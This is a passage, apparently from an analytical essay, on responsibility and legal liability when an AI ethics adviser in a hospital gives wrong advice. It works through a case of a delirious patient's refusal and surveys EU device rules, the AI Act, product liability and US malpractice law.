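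A record of first views would also help detect deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that automation bias discourages people from reasoning and checking for themselves. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises the same worry about trainees, but the warnings it cites come largely from opinion pieces and surveys. The evidence on ethics is even thinner. Ethics consultations are rare in small hospitals, so clinicians there get little practice at formal ethical analysis and have little skill to lose. The skill most worth protecting is noticing that a case raises an ethical question, because clinicians will not consult an adviser about a problem they have not noticed.

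A hospital could test for this by having ethicists grade a sample of the views that clinicians entered before seeing any advice, without telling the ethicists the dates. If clinicians' reasons become less thorough after two years of using the adviser, or if clinicians miss refusals they used to catch, the hospital should have them work some cases without it.

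## Who is responsible when the advice is wrong?

A 62-year-old retired ship's engineer comes to hospital with a high fever and gangrene in one foot. Surgeons could probably save his life by amputating below the knee, but he calmly refuses. The adviser treats his refusal as competent and classes the operation as impermissible. The surgeon accepts the refusal, and the man dies two days later. His daughter learns that he had told a nurse he could not stay for an operation because his ship sailed in the morning. He was delirious and lacked the capacity to refuse. He had no known earlier wish against amputation, so the doctors should have operated.

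When his daughter asks who is responsible, she could mean four things. She may be asking who caused the death, meaning whose actions made a difference to it. She may be asking who is to blame, meaning who could fairly have been expected to act better. She may be asking who is accountable, meaning who must explain what happened, answer for it and put right what they still can. Or she may be asking who is legally liable to pay compensation.

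Different people can be responsible in different senses. A nurse who passes on a wrong test result in good faith can help cause a death without being to blame for it. A chief executive who was on holiday at the time may have to explain the death, and an insurer may pay compensation even though it did nothing to cause it.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over the action and known enough about what they were doing. On one standard view, control means being able to act otherwise. The surgeon could have operated, so he had control. Whether he knew enough depends partly on what he should have found out. If he never opened the nurses' notes, not having read about the ship does not excuse him.

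Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can leave nobody who meets these conditions. With an ordinary machine, people blame the operator if it behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer if it does not. Someone who burns his house down with a candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the fault lies with its maker. The manual may be unwritten, as it is for candles, but it tells the operator what to expect and so gives him control. Matthias's argument then runs roughly as follows:

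1. A person is fairly responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so its maker cannot predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. The operator cannot predict this either, because no manual can describe it.
4. So for some of the harm these machines do, nobody is fairly responsible.

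One of his examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that the lift's average waiting times will improve, but no one can tell from that proof what the lift will do on a given afternoon.

The argument applies to only part of an ethics adviser. Matthias himself points out that people can inspect and correct a program made of explicit rules, but can find out what a neural network has stored only by testing it. The rule check that deletes forbidden options is such a program, so if it deletes the wrong option, somebody wrote or approved the rule that caused the error. A language model that reads the nurses' notes is much harder to inspect. But the second premise is strongest for machines that keep learning while people use them, and a hospital adviser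 does not have to keep learning. Its developer may be unable to foresee every answer, but can still decide when the model changes and what tests it must pass first.

One way to close the gap is to have a person check every answer, but this works better for the facts of a case than for the ethics. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and argues that if an expert were always available to check it, nobody would need the program. The same is true of a rural hospital that buys an adviser because it has no ethicist. Its surgeon may be unable to judge the ethical reasoning, but he can still check a fact by going back to the engineer's bed and asking him what day it is.

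*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes (2023)* replies to Matthias by looking at reactive attitudes, feelings such as resentment and gratitude through which people hold one another responsible. Anger at a car for breaking down is misplaced, and the paper argues that a similarly detached attitude is appropriate towards AI systems, which therefore do not undermine the ways people hold each other responsible. This gives the daughter a good reason not to blame the software, but it does not guarantee that any person had both the control and the knowledge that blame requires.

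Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose sharing responsibility to deal with such gaps. This is more promising, because people can take on some kinds of responsibility in advance. A school can promise to replace any coat that a child loses on a trip, even if no teacher was careless. Similarly, a hospital can decide before anyone is harmed who will explain a death and correct its causes. Somebody will then be accountable even if nobody is to blame. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, but if the daughter received only money, she still would not know why her father died.

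### Blaming the nearest person

People can also blame somebody who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps supplying emergency cooling water. But no gauge in the control room directly showed the water level they needed, and the reading they relied on instead was misleading. Newspapers blamed human error. Another case is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Airbus had already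 begun replacing sensors of this type because of icing, but had not yet replaced the ones on that aircraft. Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but argues that the coverage paid too little attention to the mistakes of everyone else involved.

Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If a bad handover then causes a crash, the autopilot has met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. An ethics adviser creates a similar problem because it only makes recommendations, so after any death its seller can say that the surgeon was free to disagree. That would be true of the engineer's surgeon even if he had ten minutes to decide and the screen showed him nothing about the ship.

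Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer rather than the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its operators could learn of the malfunction only if a patient reported pain. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones, in which operators are blamed for failures they had little control over, are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. A hospital should therefore examine the records before assigning blame.

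Her evidence comes from a handful of famous accidents and mainly concerns public blame in the United States, not legal liability. It shows how easily a rule that "the doctor decides" could lead to clinicians taking the blame for faulty software, but not how often this happens.

### Who should answer for the adviser?

Many researchers think the clinician remains responsible. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Accountability came up in 27 of them, and 13 held that the clinician remains responsible. These figures are little help in judging whether that position is right. The other 14 papers did not necessarily disagree, and most of the 140 studies concerned diagnosis, not ethical advice.

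There are good arguments for this position. The surgeon met the engineer, could have rejected the advice, and had his own duty to check whether the refusal was valid. Holding him responsible gives him a reason to check, and gives the family one person to question. But he cannot correct a fault he cannot see. Strong and colleagues describe a mismatch between responsibility and control, in which software influences what clinicians notice and how urgently they act, while clinicians remain formally responsible. They warn that making clinicians responsible does not by itself prevent predictable failures.

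Hospital staff often want clinicians to bear the main responsibility and others to share it. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 people at one NHS trust in the English West Midlands, individually or in focus groups. Of these, 28 said clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 said accountability should be partly shared with developers or the institution, so at least 11 held both views. The two views are consistent if clinicians should answer for their decisions and developers for defects that misled them. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?"

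The study is a weak guide to what doctors in general think about ethics advisers. Its participants discussed diagnostic and operational tools. Only six were doctors and two were nurses; 17 were laboratory scientists or technicians. Nouis and colleagues interviewed no patients, who might care more about getting an answer from one of the professionals than about how those professionals divide responsibility.

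Sharing responsibility is fair in principle, but it helps the daughter only if somebody specifies each party's share. Otherwise the surgeon can blame the software, the developer can blame the surgeon, and the hospital can blame both.

Developers should answer for whatever they fixed in the design. They choose the form's questions and default answers, the training cases and the tests, and nobody at the bedside can change these. The developers whom Nouis and colleagues interviewed stressed that their tools assist clinicians and do not replace them. That is a fair reason not to blame developers for every bad decision, but it doesn't excuse a badly designed form. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer may be responsible if it sells a learning machine without properly warning of the machine's dangers, even if it could not have predicted the particular accident.

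The hospital should answer first to the patient or family, and then establish who controlled the cause. It chose the adviser, approved its duties, decided which wards would use it and staffed the rota for escalated cases. It also holds most of the records, and the daughter cannot be expected to work out by herself whether a form, a rota or a model failed. *Expert Consensus Best Practices for the Safe, Ethical, and Effective Design* (Rizzo, Mozgai and colleagues, 2025), the nearest published recommendation, calls for clearly designating who is responsible for the design, operation and outcomes of health chatbots, but it gives healthcare institutions "frontline responsibility" only for telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

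One objection is that careless staff could avoid blame by letting the hospital take it. To prevent this, the hospital's explanation should identify each decision that contributed to the death and the role of the person who made it. A small hospital may lack the staff to investigate a death properly or check an update. If so, it should not install the adviser, however much it needs an ethicist.

### When people disagree about what went wrong

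Deciding who is responsible for an error is harder when people disagree about whether there was one. In *Moral diversity and the challenge of responsibility in AI-CDSS*, Liedtke and Langanke (2026) analyse responsibility for AI-based clinical decision support as a relation with seven parts. Somebody is responsible to somebody, before some authority, for an act or omission, to some extent, over some period and by some standard. For example, the surgeon might be partly responsible to the engineer's daughter, before the hospital's review panel, for accepting the refusal during those two days. The standard would be that a refusal binds only if the patient has capacity.

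They hold that unless clinicians, patients and institutions share at least a minimal standard, moral responsibility becomes unclear or merely a question of law or procedure. They also hold that software cannot be responsible, because it cannot reflect on what it does. Their article is conceptual and has no data, so it does not show how often clinicians disagree about the standard.

Most clinicians would probably apply the same standard to the engineer. But they might disagree about a woman of 88 with advanced dementia who has pushed away every tablet for a year. A nurse might think the woman's consistent refusal should count even though she lacks capacity, while a doctor might think it should not. If the adviser recommends stopping the tablets and the woman dies, the nurse and doctor will disagree about whether the advice was wrong.

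Liedtke and Langanke recommend minimal shared standards that people keep revising. The list of duties that the hospital's committee approved can be one such standard. If the list doesn't cover a case, as may happen with the woman with dementia, the hospital can still be accountable for how staff reached the decision. It can show her family whether anyone consulted them, considered the nurse's view and escalated the disagreement.

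### One death with five possible causes

In the engineer's case, the same death could have happened in at least five ways.

The rules may have lacked a duty to test capacity before accepting a refusal that will probably kill the patient. Suppose the committee approved a constraint against overriding a competent refusal and told the adviser to presume that adults have capacity. The adviser would then have treated the engineer as competent without asking about capacity. The committee had control, because it approved the list of rules and could have discovered the omission by testing the list on one case of delirium. If it had copied the list from the developer's template, the developer would also have to explain the omission, and warn every other hospital that used the template.

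The surgeon may have entered the patient's capacity incorrectly. In this version, the form covers all four abilities, but he confirms them after a two-minute conversation, without reading the nurses' notes. He controlled the entry and could have found out that it was wrong, so he is the person most clearly to blame. The hospital would share the blame if it had left him to cover three wards that night.

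A manager may have introduced the adviser in a department where nobody had tested it. Suppose the developer tested it only with patients awaiting planned surgery, and the documentation says so. The form asks whether the patient can repeat what the doctor has said, which works well enough for those patients. In the emergency department, even a delirious man may manage this for a minute or two. The manager had control over extending the adviser's use and must explain that decision. But if the documentation had promised that the adviser suited all adult inpatients, the developer would have to give the main explanation. This is Matthias's point about manuals, since the manager can control only the risks she has been told about or could reasonably discover.

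Staff may have ignored an escalation. For example, the adviser might detect that the remark about the ship conflicts with the surgeon's entry, withhold its recommendation and page the ethics consultant on call. The consultant does not reply, and after three hours the surgeon accepts the refusal, taking the lack of a recommendation to mean there is no objection. The consultant could have answered and the surgeon could have called someone else, so both had some control. If no one was on the rota that night, the manager who left it empty is more to blame than either of them.

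Finally, the supplier may have changed the language model without telling the hospital. The old version flagged remarks such as "my ship sails in the morning" as possible confusion, but the new one classifies them as travel plans. The surgeon, who has come to rely on these flags, sees none. He should still have assessed the engineer properly, but he could not have known that the flags had stopped working. The supplier did not know about the engineer, but that does not excuse it, because it chose not to tell the hospital about the change.

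| Cause | Who had most control | Who must explain it | Who must repair it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing duty | Ethics committee; developer if it supplied the list | Committee's chair | Committee adds the duty and reruns past cases |
| Wrong capacity entry | Surgeon | Surgeon | Hospital reviews his other assessments and the form |
| Use outside the tested cases | Manager who extended it | Manager; developer if it overstated the limits | Hospital withdraws it from that department and reviews cases there |
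| Ignored escalation | Consultant and surgeon; manager if the rota was empty | Whoever failed to respond or staff the rota | Hospital adds a deputy and a deadline |
| Silent model update | Supplier | Supplier, to the hospital | Supplier restores the old version and warns all its customers; hospital reviews cases since the change |

In every row the hospital gives the daughter the first explanation and apology. The third column shows who must supply the facts for it.

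If the clinician were always fully responsible, the surgeon would be to blame for all five versions of the death, even though he had the most control in only one and shared it in another. He may deserve some blame in the other three for accepting a fatal refusal too readily, but disciplining him would not add the missing duty or restore the old model, so the next delirious patient would be in the same danger.

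None of these causes leaves a complete responsibility gap, because in each case somebody could have known better and acted differently. A gap is more likely if everyone does their job well. Suppose the supplier announces the update, the hospital reruns its test cases without finding a problem, and the surgeon examines the engineer carefully during a lucid hour. The model then misses a remark that no tester had thought of. There may be nobody to blame, as sometimes happens when a delirious patient deceives a careful doctor who uses no software. The hospital must still explain the death, and the developer must add the remark to its tests.

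### The records each party must keep

An investigator can tell the five causes apart only if someone recorded the right information beforehand. Each party therefore needs records that would answer the investigator's questions.

| Who keeps the record | What it contains | What it would reveal about the engineer's death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics committee | Approved duties, with version numbers and reasons for each change | Whether the rules required a capacity test |
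| Clinician | The facts entered, the patient's own words, and reasons for following or rejecting the advice | Whether anyone tested his capacity, and how |
| Hospital | Approved wards and patient groups; the advice as it appeared on the screen; the time of every escalation and reply | Whether the adviser was suitable for that department, and who ignored the page |
| Developer or supplier | Test cases and results; every change to the model, with its date and the hospitals told | Whether an update had disabled the flag |

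The supplier's records matter as much as the surgeon's. If the hospital logs every button the surgeon presses but keeps no record of changes to the model, all the evidence will be about the surgeon, who will probably be blamed whatever the cause. Strong and colleagues found only six studies that proposed measures such as documenting when and how AI influenced a decision. More than twice as many kept responsibility with the clinician, who would need that documentation for a defence.

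Bisson, Lennerz and colleagues propose an auditable record of an AI agent's inputs, outputs and reasoning, along with the identity of the person who can overrule it. The proposal is untested, and they acknowledge that such records could become too long for an ethics committee to review without templates and training. A language model's written reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer, so the hospital should keep it but treat the entries, versions and times as better evidence.

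Clinicians should record a reason whether they follow the advice or reject it. In its guidance, the American Medical Association asks physicians to explain themselves only when they depart from an ethics committee's recommendation. If the same rule applied to software, agreeing would be quicker for a tired surgeon, which would add to automation bias. One sentence about the patient is usually enough, such as "He understands that he will die and says he has always dreaded losing a leg."

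An administrator in the study by Nouis and colleagues described logging every recommendation and whether staff followed or overrode it, and investigating both the software and its users when errors recurred. This is good practice, but staff at the same trust worried that audit logs were not part of its process for investigating serious incidents. The hospital should add the logs to that process, so that anyone investigating the engineer's death automatically receives the relevant log.

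Logs of real cases are too small to detect a silent update quickly. Suppose a hospital uses its adviser 32 times a year, the median number of ethics consultations in large American hospitals, and an update raises the adviser's error rate from 2% to 10%. In the next three months it will handle about eight cases. If errors are independent, the chance that none of the eight contains one is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

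There is a 43% chance that the log would contain no sign of the problem, even if staff recognised every error. Rerunning 100 stored cases on the day of the update would almost certainly expose an error rate that high, if the stored cases resemble the real ones. The hospital can do this only if it knows about the update, so the supplier should give notice before every change, including those it considers minor.

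### Appeals by patients

A patient can challenge a decision only if she knows that an adviser influenced it. Staff who consult one should therefore tell the patient, unless an emergency makes that impossible. She should be able to see and correct the facts recorded about her, and to ask someone not involved in the decision to review it. Bisson, Lennerz and colleagues likewise include patients and their proxies among the people who could question or reject an AI agent's decisions.

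The review must happen in time to change the decision, so doctors should postpone any disputed treatment that can safely wait. The appeal should cover the doctors' decision as well as the software's advice. Otherwise, a surgeon could defend a bad decision by showing that the adviser had worked as designed. The record should include the patient's objection, the reviewer's answer and any resulting change to the rules. If several patients challenge the same kind of entry, the committee should examine the form.

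Patients and their families will appeal some errors much more often than others. A competent patient whose doctors override her refusal has good reason to complain. The engineer was confused and got what he asked for, so he had no reason to complain, and his daughter learned of the mistake only because a nurse had written down the remark about the ship. A patient with no visitors might die in the same way without anyone questioning it. The hospital should therefore have an independent clinician review every refusal that led to a death, whether or not anybody appeals.

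## What does the law require of developers, clinicians and institutions?

Neither the EU nor the United States appears to have a law specifically for machine ethics advisers. A developer's duties therefore depend on whether the adviser counts as a medical device, a high-risk AI system or a product, and courts have not yet settled any of these questions. Clinicians and hospitals remain subject to the ordinary law of consent and negligence, whatever software they use.

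### Is ethical advice a medical device?

In the EU, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), endorsed by representatives of the member states, sets out a series of steps for applying this definition. An adviser easily meets most of the criteria because it does more than store or look up records and it works for the benefit of individual patients. A library of general ethics guidance would fail the individual-benefit step because it does not concern any particular patient.

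The last step is to decide whether the software has a medical purpose of its own. Under the guidance, software is treated as a device if it analyses a patient's history and symptoms to recommend therapy, and an adviser's answer does affect which treatment the patient gets. One could still argue that an adviser has no medical purpose, because it takes the diagnosis and prognosis as given, and whether the surgeon may transfuse the bleeding woman is a question about her rights. A program that only checks a recorded refusal against a list of duties is probably not a device, but METHAD probably would be if somebody sold it for clinical use, because it weighs the patient's prognosis and returns a number for or against treatment.

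The risk of harm determines how strictly the rules apply to software that is a medical device, but not whether software counts as one. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration or a surgical intervention, and to class III, the strictest, if a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A mistake about a refused transfusion can kill, so the same adviser could be either outside the regulation or in class III. This gives developers a strong reason to describe the product as ethics rather than medicine, though regulators also look at its sales material.

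The rules may also discourage developers from adding a useful safety feature, a search of the nurses' notes for signs of delirium. Because this search looks for a medical condition, an adviser that includes it is much more likely to count as a medical device than one that accepts whatever the surgeon enters about the patient's capacity. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which software counts as a device.

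American law starts from a similar definition, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration dated 29 January, explains how the agency reads the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals. An adviser that reads notes passes, but one that interprets a care home resident's continuous heart monitor does not.
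2. It works from medical information. A patient's refusal should qualify, since one of the FDA's examples takes patient preferences as an input. Old emails used to predict her wishes are more doubtful.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, and does not direct the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he does not have to rely mainly on the software.

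The FDA recently changed how it applies the third criterion. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single answer instead of a list of options was a device. The 2026 guidance still excludes a "specific" output or directive from the exemption, but the FDA says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA Law Blog finds this confusing. The policy is especially hard to apply to ethics. For example, a transfusion is clinically appropriate for the bleeding woman and is wrong only because she has refused it.

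A developer could avoid the problem by offering a prioritised list of options, which the FDA accepts. But in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, doctors accepted a wrong first answer most often when it came in a ranked list.

The fourth criterion is a bigger obstacle. The FDA holds that software intended for urgent decisions cannot meet it, because the user is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. An adviser sold for cases like the bleeding woman's would therefore fall outside the exemption.

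The exemption also depends on who uses the software. The FDA classes decision support for patients and family carers as a device, which would include the informal guidance for relatives that METHAD's designers suggested. Staff count as health professionals only if a state or other authority has licensed, registered or certified them to provide health care. Nurses and clinical social workers qualify, but many of the chaplains and ethicists who help run American ethics services do not.

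| What the adviser does | EU medical device? | Exempt in the US? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks a recorded refusal against a list of duties | Probably not | Probably, unless urgent; it may not be a device at all |
| Scores a treatment from 0 to 1 | Probably | Doubtful, because it gives one output |
| Looks for signs of delirium in the notes | Very likely | Possibly, unless urgent |
| Predicts a patient's wishes from her emails | Unclear | Doubtful, because of the inputs |
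| Advises relatives directly | Depends on the advice | No |

None of the FDA's examples of exempt software gives ethical advice, so these answers are informed guesses. A developer should ask the regulator before selling the product.

### The EU's AI Act

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. The hospital is normally the deployer. The Act also covers a provider outside the EU that puts its system on the EU market, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

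An adviser is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, which generally means class IIa or above. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's third annex, which includes triage of patients in emergency care. Software that chose between Ana, Ben and Carl for the last bed might count as emergency triage, but an adviser that only checked refusals would not.

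The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties. They now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

From then on, the provider of a high-risk adviser must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works, test its accuracy and build in logging. It must design the adviser so that a person can oversee it, taking automation bias into account. After the sale, it must monitor performance and report serious incidents. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, watch for problems, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An injured patient may take longer than that to discover the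 cause of the harm, so a hospital should keep the logs as long as it keeps the medical record.

A high-risk adviser already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, both provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Replacing the underlying language model looks like a significant change, but the regulation does not give that example. A supplier that wanted to keep the exemption would have a reason to classify every update as minor.

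Medical devices remain subject to both the device rules and the AI Act. However, the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties can be set aside where device law protects people at least as well. The Commission has also proposed revising the device regulation, so a developer planning for 2028 cannot yet know exactly which rules will apply.

If the adviser is not high-risk, little of this applies. People who talk to a chatbot must still be told that it is a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened that duty, and they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

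### What an injured patient must prove in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the 1985 product liability rules and expressly counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026; a correction in May 2026 made that date one day earlier. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disputed how far those apply to software.

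Suppose the delirious engineer's daughter sues the developer as his heir. She must prove that the adviser was defective, that her father suffered a type of damage the directive covers, such as death or personal injury, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider factors including the product's instructions, its foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning.

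A bereaved family would find it very hard to prove this about a language model, so the directive makes it easier. Once the daughter has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In certain situations, the court must also presume that part of her case is true.

| What the court presumes | When |
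| --- | --- |
| A defect | The developer fails to disclose the evidence; or the adviser breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or an obvious malfunction caused the damage |
| Causation | The adviser was defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect |
| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that what she needs to prove is likely |

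The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. The last is probably the most useful in a claim about a language model, though the daughter still needs some evidence, such as test results showing that an update stopped the adviser from flagging confused remarks. The "obvious malfunction" presumption is easier to apply to an adviser that displays another patient's refusal than to one that gives bad reasoning in fluent prose.

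Classification also matters here because there are fewer mandatory safety rules for an adviser to have breached if it is neither a medical device nor high-risk under the AI Act. Even if it is high-risk, a family harmed in early 2028 could not rely on AI Act duties that start that August.

Several other provisions stop developers from avoiding liability by blaming a clinician. If the surgeon was also at fault, the developer still owes the family the same amount, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the surgeon or the hospital. The developer cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract. Nor can it avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale, if the cause was a software update under its control. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states may remove this defence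 for specific kinds of product.

A hospital could also become liable as a manufacturer if it develops an adviser for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's without the maker's consent and then puts it into service. Ethics committees that rewrite an adviser's list of duties should therefore get the maker's written agreement. In other cases, the directive leaves the liability of hospitals and doctors to national negligence law. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal on fault-based claims involving AI.

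The directive gives the bleeding woman little recourse if her surgeon follows bad advice and transfuses her by force. She is alive and physically better off, so unless she suffers medically recognised psychological harm, she may have no damage that the directive covers, even though the adviser failed to provide what its constraint was supposed to guarantee.

### Malpractice, hospitals and software makers in the United States

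Her position is better under the law of battery, which treats unwanted medical treatment as a wrong in itself. In the classic case, Malette v. Shulman (1990), a doctor transfused an unconscious Jehovah's Witness despite the card in her purse refusing blood. Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000, although the transfusion may well have saved her life. American courts generally follow the same principle when a doctor knows of a valid refusal. A surgeon could not defend himself by saying the software had recommended the transfusion.

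The engineer's daughter would instead bring a malpractice claim, because the surgeon accepted a refusal he should have questioned. She would have to show that he fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done, and that this caused the death. Expert witnesses usually establish the standard. Since there are still no known published reports of hospitals using these advisers, failing to consult one is very unlikely to count as negligence. A surgeon who follows one would still have to assess the patient's capacity.

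Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence, and many states also hold them liable for their own. In Thompson v. Nason Hospital (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court listed four duties: to maintain safe facilities and equipment, to choose competent doctors, to oversee patient care, and to adopt and enforce adequate policies. A hospital could breach the first or last of these duties by installing an adviser on a ward where nobody has tested it, or by leaving the escalation rota empty.

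Claims against the software's maker are less certain, because American courts have not agreed on when software is a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by readers poisoned after relying on a mushroom guide, reasoning that the ideas in a book are not a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI proceed against its maker. An ethics adviser resembles both the book and the app. Omitting a question about capacity from its form looks like a design defect, while a poor argument about autonomy looks more like a bad idea in a book. Many states also let makers of drugs and devices meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, and a developer would probably claim the same protection.

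### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Juries decide many American malpractice trials, so laypeople's views on following AI advice can affect a physician's liability. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection.

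*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard, Bruno and colleagues, 2025) examined how about 1,300 participants judged radiologists who missed a diagnosis. It is a related experiment more than a strict replication. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had also missed, about 50% of participants sided with the patient. When the AI had caught the bleed, about 73% did. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. In the brain-bleed case, participants were markedly less likely to blame the radiologist if they knew how often the AI raised false alarms.

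Respecting the bleeding woman's refusal is the standard course, so a surgeon should be legally safer if he follows an adviser that recommends it. The second result is more worrying. If a surgeon overrules an adviser and turns out to be wrong, there is a record of the warning he ignored, and fear of this could push him to follow advice he doubts. A developer can reduce this pressure by publishing how often its adviser is wrong.

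These experiments are a rough guide at best. Participants read short stories online and did not hear expert witnesses or argue with other jurors. Most malpractice claims also end before a verdict. Neither study involved ethical advice, and a juror who forgives an unusual treatment decision might be much less forgiving of a surgeon who sedated a patient to override her wishes.

### Discrimination and state AI laws

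Federal rules from 2024 require hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their clinical decision support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. The rules cover paper tools as well as software, whether or not the FDA regulates them. Their definition is broad enough to include an ethics adviser, and they would certainly matter for a preference predictor that uses ethnicity.

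A separate disability rule from the same year restricts methods that discount the value of extending a disabled person's life when a hospital uses them to deny treatment or offer it on worse terms. An adviser that ranks patients by quality-adjusted years could easily discount that value. States have challenged parts of both sets of rules in court, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on them.

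Several state laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026 also apply to AI in care, though none of these concerns ethical advice as such:

- Texas allows practitioners to use AI recommendations on diagnosis and treatment if they review the resulting records, and requires disclosure to the patient. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure when providers use AI in treatment. In an emergency, the disclosure can come later.
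- Illinois bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy and from conducting therapy with clients.
- California has since January 2026 prohibited AI products from implying that they are licensed health professionals.

American states do not license clinical ethicists, so a company could probably call its chatbot an "ethicist" without implying that it holds a health care licence. The California rule would then not cover the title, even though it might make a surgeon trust the chatbot more.

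### Would an ethics committee's immunity cover software?

Successful claims against human ethics consultants are rare. The treating doctor makes the decision and is the more obvious person to sue. Some states also protect ethics committees by statute. Maryland, for example, requires hospitals to have a patient care advisory committee and does not hold members liable for advice they give in good faith.

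In Texas, a committee's opinion can have legal force. If a doctor refuses to continue life-sustaining treatment that a patient or family wants, a committee reviews the refusal. If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital must continue treatment for 25 days while the family looks for another provider, and may then stop. Doctors and hospitals that follow the procedure are immune from liability. The quality of the committee's reasoning therefore matters much more than it would in the purely advisory role that the American Medical Association describes.

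Laws like these probably would not protect a developer. They cover committees, their members, or people who follow a set procedure, and software is none of these. "Good faith" also describes a person's honesty, which a program does not have. If a committee consulted an adviser and then reached its own view, its members would presumably keep their protection, but it would not extend to the company that sold the adviser. A surgeon who consults only the software has not consulted a committee, and in Texas he would not have completed the required review.

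Legislators could extend the committees' immunity to developers, but they should not. The best argument for extending it is that developers who fear lawsuits may produce advice too hedged to use. Immunity makes sense for committees because their members are often hospital staff doing unpaid extra work, who might refuse to serve if a family could sue them. A company, however, can test its product, insure itself and include the cost in the price. It can also repeat one mistake in hundreds of hospitals.

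### Who owes what

If responsibility were divided fairly, developers would answer for the adviser's design, clinicians for what they enter and decide, and the hospital for giving the family the first explanation. The table compares this division with the law.

| Regime | Developer | Clinician | Hospital | Departure from a fair allocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU device rules and AI Act | Safety, testing, documentation and monitoring, if the adviser is a device or high-risk | Oversight, if the hospital assigns it | Follow instructions, train staff, keep logs | A developer can avoid most duties if its product counts as ethics and not medicine |
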